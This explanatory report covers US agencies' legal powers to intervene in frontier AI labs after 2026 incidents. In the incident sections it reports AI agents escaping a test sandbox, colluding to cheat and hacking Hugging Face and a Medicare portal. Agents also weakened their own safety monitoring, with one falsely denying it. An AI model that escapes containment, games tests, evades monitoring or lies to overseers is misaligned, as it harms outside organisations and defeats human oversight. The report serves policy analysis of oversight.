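# Government intervention in frontier AI companies after incidents: the powers of defence and security agencies

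## What it means for a government to intervene in an AI company

A government intervenes in an AI company when it acts to change what the company does with one of its systems. It might phone to ask for a delay or send officials to run the company. Frontier AI companies, or labs, are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, though Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build frontier models.

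Until recently, government intervention in AI companies was mostly a subject for working papers. In the summer of 2026, models under test at leading labs broke into other organisations' computers, and the US government began to restrict and delay releases. The hard case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly stop or contain it. Statutes and bills define the phrase differently. Whether an agency could do anything useful at that point depends on what it can gain access to and what the law lets it do.

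### What there is to reach

A lab makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a huge list of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the lab's consent. Nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, so an agency that obtained them would still have to run the model and observe what it does.

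Inference means running a trained model, which happens on servers. These servers matter most when a government is trying to stop a runaway system, because a model does nothing when it isn't running. Halting a training run prevents a future model but doesn't affect existing ones.

Many of these servers do not belong to the lab. Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate the computing infrastructure on which most developers train and run their models (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). A cloud provider can cut off a customer in real time, whereas limits on chip sales take longer to have an effect. So an agency with leverage over the provider might stop a system without the lab's help. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that officials with broad authority to cut off computing could use it against companies the governing party dislikes.

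Logs and staff are easier to overlook. The logs record which commands a system issued and which machines it accessed, and investigators would need them to work out how far it had got. The staff know which of many thousands of running jobs to end and what else will break when they do. Without their cooperation, an agency would probably lose hours when it needed to act quickly.

### The agencies

Seven American bodies come up again and again, and they differ a great deal in what they can make a private company do.

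- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-making agency. Surveillance orders aside, it has no general power to tell an American company to stop, change or hand over a model.
- The rest of the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) buys AI for the armed forces. It can set terms in its contracts and exclude a supplier, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. It can also put its own orders ahead of other customers' under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence.
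- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president. The job carries no command over AI companies.
- The FBI investigates crimes and foreign spying. It can compel a company to hand over evidence, usually with a judge's warrant or a grand jury's subpoena, but it needs a case to investigate.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies. Private companies mostly get advice and services from it.
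- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It can bind a company with a single letter, and criminal penalties stand behind the letter.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests models before release. Companies take part voluntarily; the James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of new regulation, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024.

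Expertise and legal power therefore belong to different agencies. The NSA probably knows more than anyone else in government about AI systems that hack, but it has little power to give a lab orders. BIS, a trade office, can take a model off the market within hours.

President Trump moved the security agencies closer to the labs during 2026. In a June memorandum, he told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, according to *Trump names national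 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). A task force of this kind has no powers beyond those its members hold in their own agencies.

### Where an agency gets its power

An American agency may act only under a statute or the Constitution. Many statutes mention national security as a purpose, but that purpose alone does not authorize an official to give a company orders. The Supreme Court applied this limit even to a wartime president in 1952, when it ruled in the *Youngstown* case against Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

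Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

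Trump had little choice about the disclaimer. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, either an existing one, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have immediately blocked a compulsory scheme without one. It also warns against dismissing voluntary schemes as empty, since large companies may gain privileged positions by joining them.

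Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Their view is reasonable, but an agency that takes on the responsibility still needs a statute before it can impose anything on an unwilling lab.

Congress has not yet written such a statute for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, but the federal proposals are still pending. Meanwhile, federal officials have used older laws on exports, procurement and wartime production. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, objected that the administration had used export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for.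 How well these older laws fit frontier AI will matter at almost every step.

### Five degrees and three targets

Government interventions differ in how much pressure they put on a company. The mildest is a request, which needs no statute because the company may refuse. OpenAI agreed to such a request in June 2026, when it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

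Inspection means testing a lab's models or examining its logs and records. A lab may allow this voluntarily, as the labs do with CAISI, or a statute may require it to.

Restricting a company means forbidding something it would otherwise do, such as releasing a model or giving foreigners access to it. Commanding a company means ordering it to take some action, such as filling a government contract ahead of its other work. An order to shut down a running system is also a command, because engineers have to find the right processes and end them.

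In the most extreme form of intervention, the government's own staff or people it appoints run the company or its machines in place of the management.

In practice, these degrees of intervention overlap, especially the milder ones. The Center for American Progress argues that once the government had used export controls on Anthropic, no other lab could treat an official request as merely a request, and that the testing programme is now voluntary "in name only". In an interview published by The Information (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*), Emil Michael promised to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that do not cooperate. The James Madison Institute shares the Center's worry about political abuse, but it would keep testing voluntary and give the government no formal choke point, because later administrations would inherit it.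 Neither position offers much help with a lab that has lost control of a system and refuses to respond to officials.

The target of an intervention matters as much as its degree. Customers usually reach a released model through servers that the company controls or rents, so the company can withdraw it quickly. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June export order, and did so by switching two models off for everyone.

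An unreleased model inside the company is harder to control by law. It has no customers to cut off, and a ban on release doesn't affect what it does in the lab. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July was an unreleased research prototype. The 30-day window in Trump's order would not necessarily have covered it, because the 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to share a model with partners. But an unreleased model is fairly easy to stop technically. Even if it can break into other people's computers over the internet, shutting down the lab's servers stops it as long as its weights remain there.

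An order to the developer cannot bring back a copy of the system that is already outside the company. A thief might have taken it, the company might have published the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model), or, in the worst case, the system might have copied itself onto other machines. Agencies would then have to act against the computers running the copy, which belong to other people and may be in other countries. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating published weights.

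### The powers already on the books

Two years before these events, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, reviewed whether the government could manage "AI Oversight" under existing laws. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) defined this as a comprehensive regime to track and license the chips used for frontier AI, the creation of frontier models, and the spread of those models. They examined eleven groups of laws in descending order of likely usefulness, and deliberately included some authorities that they expected to run into serious trouble in court.

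Bullock and colleagues put the Defense Production Act first, partly because Congress has broadened its definition of "national defense" so much, and partly because the Biden administration was already using it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and their safety tests. They were cautious about bolder uses of it. No administration had used the power to allocate materials and facilities since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic officials used the statute to get masks and ventilators made, but never to stop a company from making something.

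Export controls came second, and their appeal was speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular item or activity now needs a licence. This avoids the public rulemaking that normally takes months. BIS sent such a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, and it took effect immediately. The main legal risk was the First Amendment, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. Bullock and colleagues thought the government might do better in court with model weights, because weights instruct a computer and communicate nothing to a human reader.

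Emergency economic powers over dealings with foreigners, conditions on federal contracts and grants, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers came next. Foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust and the laws on biological and chemical weapons followed, and the rules on dangerous pathogens came last.

They concluded that existing law might provide parts of a licensing regime, but that a complete one would require Congress to act.

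Bullock and colleagues were asking about licensing, however, and a power poorly suited to licensing might still be useful in a single emergency. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the obvious candidate. In a proclaimed national emergency, it lets the president close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which on a generous reading include the computers in a data centre. Bullock and colleagues describe the power as never used and rate its use for oversight as unlikely, but it is nearly the only one in their survey that deals directly with switching machines off.

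The government has since used or threatened to use several of the powers they listed. They had judged new uses of export controls on AI likely in the near future, and in June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The Pentagon has also used its position as a buyer against Anthropic, and Michael's threat covers a range of executive tools. But Trump repealed the Biden order that created the reporting scheme.

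### Main events of 2026

Most of these dates come from Spencer Fane and the Center for American Progress.

- February: the Pentagon begins a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which it seeks to label a supply-chain risk.
- April: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with a large jump in hacking ability.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing.
- 4 June: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a 269-page draft of a federal frontier AI law.
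- 12 June: BIS requires a licence before any foreign national may use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- About 1 July: the Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic in return for commitments.
- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that two of its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.
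- 1 August: the deadline for the testing framework passes with nothing public.
- 3 August: five senators ask the administration which legal powers it means to use.
- 5 August: the White House is working with companies on secret safety measures, Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.
- 27 August: the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, its deputy director says, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
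- 2 September: the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.
- 4 October: Trump names Jay Clayton to lead the AI task force.
- 13 October: the framework is still unpublished, Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

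## When an AI company has lost control of a system: the incidents of 2026

So far, loss of control has meant unintended behaviour that the developer cannot promptly stop or contain. The behaviour must also come from the system itself rather than from a person directing it. Otherwise, the definition would also cover a thief's use of a stolen model.

A jailbreak doesn't meet that condition. The user words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse, but the user is still directing the model, and the company can close the account. Misuse by a customer is similar but requires no trick. Theft of the weights is worse, because the company can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computers, but the thief still decides what the stolen model does, at least at first.

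Ordinary software faults are harder to distinguish from loss of control. A payroll program that pays everyone twice is acting against its owner's intentions with nobody directing it, and may take hours to stop. But it only repeats the same mistake, whereas an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can look for another route when an engineer blocks the one it was using, so repairing the fault that let it out may not end the problem.

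The word "cannot" is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a company could end a process within a minute but doesn't know that the process is breaking into someone's computers. On a strict reading, the company still has control because its off switch works, but on a looser reading it has lost control because nobody is going to use the switch. An unaware company needs a warning, while a company that knows what is happening and still can't stop it needs help from somebody with access to the machines. Emergency powers matter most in the second case.

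### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open connection to the internet. It had also reduced the models' safeguards on purpose, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, because it is hard to measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack.

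Agents running on these models got out to the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. That day, news broke that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

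Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert about odd behaviour in the test only on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared the credentials each had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

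OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff had failed for weeks to notice the models colluding to cheat.

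The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and read some internal data. They also used login details left exposed on the internet to get into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models its users download.

Observers told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that this was the first real-world case of a company losing control of an AI model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if a lab can't contain one like this. Sceptics quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) pointed out that people at OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards, so the result shouldn't have been very surprising. John Thickstun,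 a computer scientist at Cornell, added that calling models dangerous also makes them sound powerful, and that OpenAI has investors to impress. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that a sandbox with a link to a software-download service was never truly sealed.

The models acted against OpenAI's intentions and without direction from any outsider, which weakens the point about safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the measures that stop a model from hacking, but it had left the isolation in place and plainly didn't want the models to leave.

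Whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents is less clear. For eleven days it had the means to do so but didn't know it needed to. It stopped the active tests soon after the alert, which looks like control in the strict sense, but the rest of the clean-up was slow. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI thought it had shut down the prototype's whole family of models by 23 July, but six days later it found one more version still running. A company that takes nine days to find every running version of a model has limited control over it at best. Still, OpenAI was unaware of the incident for most of its duration, and it never spent a long period trying and failing to stop the agents.

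No government agency gave any orders. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, published a notice about it the next day. Neither response drew on a legal power, because anyone may monitor events or publish advice. The police could have investigated a crime, but nobody knew who the attacker was when Hugging Face contacted them. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and the affected companies, but no government agency.

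### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face incident, it found an incident involving Medicare that it had missed in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency in charge, Services Australia, that the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government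 website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. About four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they read the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Signals Directorate the same day, according to a chronology that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiled from press reports. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

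OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded before Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

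The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a study by the prime minister's department, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials weren't sure whether the breach was novel, so they were late to consider what it meant for policy.

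OpenAI did not control what its agent did that morning, and for almost eight weeks nobody at the company had recorded that anything was wrong. By the time anyone knew, there was nothing left to stop, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept a way back into the server. This was therefore a loss of control only in the loose sense, and an emergency shutdown power would have been useless. Australia needed an earlier message, sent to a more appropriate recipient.

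### Claude models on real networks

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, according to a summary of that summer's disclosures by the consultancy Sibenco. By 9 September Anthropic had made four such incidents public, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The tests were meant to measure hacking ability. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

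These cases look much more like an ordinary fault. Somebody set up the network wrongly, and the models roughly followed the test instructions, which had described the targets as practice ones. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to the aims it had trained into the models, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything.

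Both accounts can be true. The misconfiguration gave the models a way out, but a more careful system would have stopped when it detected signs that the network belonged to a real company. The case for loss of control in the strict sense is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since there is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop a model and failed.

Anthropic's assessment leaves out a separate incident, which British government testers were close enough to the testing to report themselves. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026), so the problem is not limited to two careless labs.

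Labs sometimes discover these incidents partly by chance. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal version of Mythos had gained access it should not have had. The company found out after the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases with no outside victim. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

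These incidents did the least harm of any that year. OpenAI could still have stopped the agents, so it hadn't lost control by the strict definition. But a company that relies on monitoring to learn when it needs to act can fail to find out if an agent turns the monitoring down. The false denial makes this more worrying, because asking the agent is one of the few other ways to find out. OpenAI doesn't seem to know whether the agents misread an instruction or tend to remove whatever slows a task down. Clearer instructions may be enough to fix the first problem but won't help much with the second.

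### OpenAI's pauses and the FTC's subpoenas

The strongest measures against a misbehaving AI system in 2026 came from its developer, OpenAI. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

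*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now runs frontier training with no live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

An agency probably could not do this as well, because OpenAI's engineers knew which runs to stop and needed nobody's permission. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to begin, how much to stop and when it was safe to start again. The second pause followed another escape to the internet, two months after the company had begun tightening its research systems because of the first escape. A voluntary pause depends on managers who want one, and a lab that feared losing its lead might well choose not to pause for eleven days.

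The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the first American agency known to have used compulsory powers over these incidents. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, in an inquiry it had opened that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

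The FTC has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can investigate whether a company told its customers the truth about its safeguards, and it can obtain documents that a lab would rather keep private. This power is poorly suited to an emergency, because a subpoena produces documents after weeks of argument between lawyers and doesn't stop a process running on a server.

### How a government finds out

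Nothing required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, according to Booth. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Officials who relied on such announcements would have learned of most cases months after they happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

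The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Booth writes that under both laws an incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told him that only "the most grievous incidents" would get reported. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but the final text didn't, after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

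SB 53's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. One item on the list requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Of the 2026 incidents, the one in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to this description. It was the least harmful incident of the year, but may have been the most likely to require a report. OpenAI could reasonably argue, however, that two over-persistent agents do not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

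Reporting rules often exempt tests, and this causes trouble. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, names the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, yet would require reports only of events outside structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out. Labs run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and without an exemption they would have to report it constantly. But the Hugging Face and Claude incidents both began as tests. A better rule would exempt a test only if the system affected nothing outside it.

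A separate federal scheme covers cyber incidents in general. Under a 2022 statute, companies in critical sectors such as energy, finance and information technology must report serious intrusions to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for finalising it from October 2025 to May 2026. The duty falls on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, which in July would have been Hugging Face, if it were large enough to be covered. Hugging Face had gone to the police anyway, although it could not name the attacker. OpenAI might also have had to report as a victim, because its agents had broken into its own research systems too.

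Australia may go further than any of these laws. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents in general, including "misaligned behaviour", with a deadline. Such a rule would cover both the Medicare breach and the weakened monitoring.

Even a good reporting law is limited, because the deadline runs only from when the company discovers the problem. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour deadline from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, but the agent had already finished with the portal in June.

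## Voluntary testing and official requests: the NSA's part

A government that learns of a dangerous model in time will usually start by asking the company to act. A company can respond to a phone call within an afternoon, while a regulator would need months to impose the same measure. But the officials who ask often hold other powers, or work with people who do, so the company has to guess how the government would respond to a refusal.

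In 2026 the Trump administration asked labs to submit models for testing, to hold back a release and to stop one line of research. The NSA was responsible for much of this.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Trump's order of 2 June covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop the classified test and set a threshold. The NSA's director must consult CISA and White House advisers before deciding which models cross it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that habitually deceives its developer, is not covered unless its hacking ability also crosses the threshold.

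The order doesn't mention loss of control. Loss of control can involve hacking, which is how the models escaped OpenAI's test in July. But a hacking test measures how well a model can break into computers, and the NSA couldn't tell from a high score whether the model is likely to try it unprompted.

A developer that takes part gives the government early access to its models. It can also ask whether a model still in development is covered, and help officials choose the trusted partners. The order sets no minimum period and no penalty for staying out. It also has no provision for what happens if the testers find something alarming, so they could only tell the developer and ask it to wait.

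A company can decline to give access, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies the label through a secret benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right about released models, which the NSA can test as any customer could, but the agency would normally need the developer's help to run an unreleased one. The label creates no legal duty under the order, though investors and other officials might still react to it.

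The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warned that a government collection of sensitive details about frontier models would attract hackers.

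CAISI was already doing similar work. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later Trump gave the decision on covered models to the NSA and left Commerce with a consulting role. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports are correct, outsiders lost one of their few ways to check what the government was learning.

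### The unpublished framework

The order called for a voluntary framework to set out the practical terms. Officials finished it at the start of August and reviewed it with a handful of companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. The test and the threshold were always going to be secret, but the framework was not classified, and observers had expected to read it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

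Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people who attended the briefings. A covered model is a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

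The exclusion is easy to defend legally, since a voluntary scheme can't bind a Chinese lab or recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it leaves the releases that are hardest to undo untested. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the talks said the scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a worry in the industry that firms without a briefing might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining. By October, Conner was still asking whether the terms stop a lab from sharing its models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose own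 institute tests frontier models.

Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to "all" models. DiMolfetta noted that this might mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing it for security. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet let the NSA see an unreleased system.

These kinds of access serve different purposes, and the NSA has an interest in more than one. It was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites. The agency that decides whether a model is too good at hacking therefore also uses models for that ability. A lab might reasonably wonder whether a delay protects the public or gives the NSA a head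 start, though the agency's dual role doesn't make its tests wrong.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received its best-known request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, according to the Center for American Progress. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

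The request also went further than Trump's order, which contains nothing about holding a model back from the public once trusted partners have it. There was therefore no rule on how long OpenAI's limited release might last. It lasted about two weeks, until the administration gave what Axios called a "green light".

A "green light" implies waiting for permission, but no published evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI. The company complied, objected in public and was able to go ahead with its release fairly quickly. That is roughly how a voluntary request should work, except that this one came two weeks after the export order against Anthropic.

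### What the law lets the NSA do

The NSA has two main jobs. It collects foreign intelligence from communications and other signals, under Executive Order 12333 of 1981 and the surveillance statutes. It also protects "national security systems", the computers that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. President George H. W. Bush made the NSA's director the national manager for these systems in 1990. In 2022 President Biden authorized the director to issue binding directives to the agencies that run them.

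Neither job makes the NSA a regulator of private companies. If the Pentagon runs a lab's model on a classified network, the NSA can insist on security conditions for that copy, but it has no authority over the same model on the lab's own servers. Surveillance law can oblige a communications company to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, but such an order doesn't let the agency halt a training run or delay a product.

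Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They therefore can't classify a mathematical result that a lab's model finds on the lab's own computers, unless a contract or some other arrangement brings the result under government control.

The NSA could still be useful if a lab lost control of a system. With the lab's consent, NSA specialists could help work out how the system was getting past the lab's defences. If the system had copied itself to servers abroad, the NSA might be the agency best placed to find it, since searching foreign networks is its ordinary work. But the NSA would have to ask the lab to provide logs and access and to shut the system down.

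### The request to stop work on encryption

The most far-reaching request of the year concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and passwords private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

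VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He said the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or say what legal power, if any, officials had used. The two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 could account for part of the claim. If there are others, outsiders cannot tell whether their developers agreed to wait or felt they had no choice.

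Reuters added details the next day in a story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei had been unsure whether every lab paused, but Reuters' two anonymous sources said all three had, at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research came to a near standstill in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

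The same sources said the NSA was considering rules for after the pause. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Since the NSA lacks the power to impose them on private research, another agency would have to find a legal basis, or the companies would have to agree.

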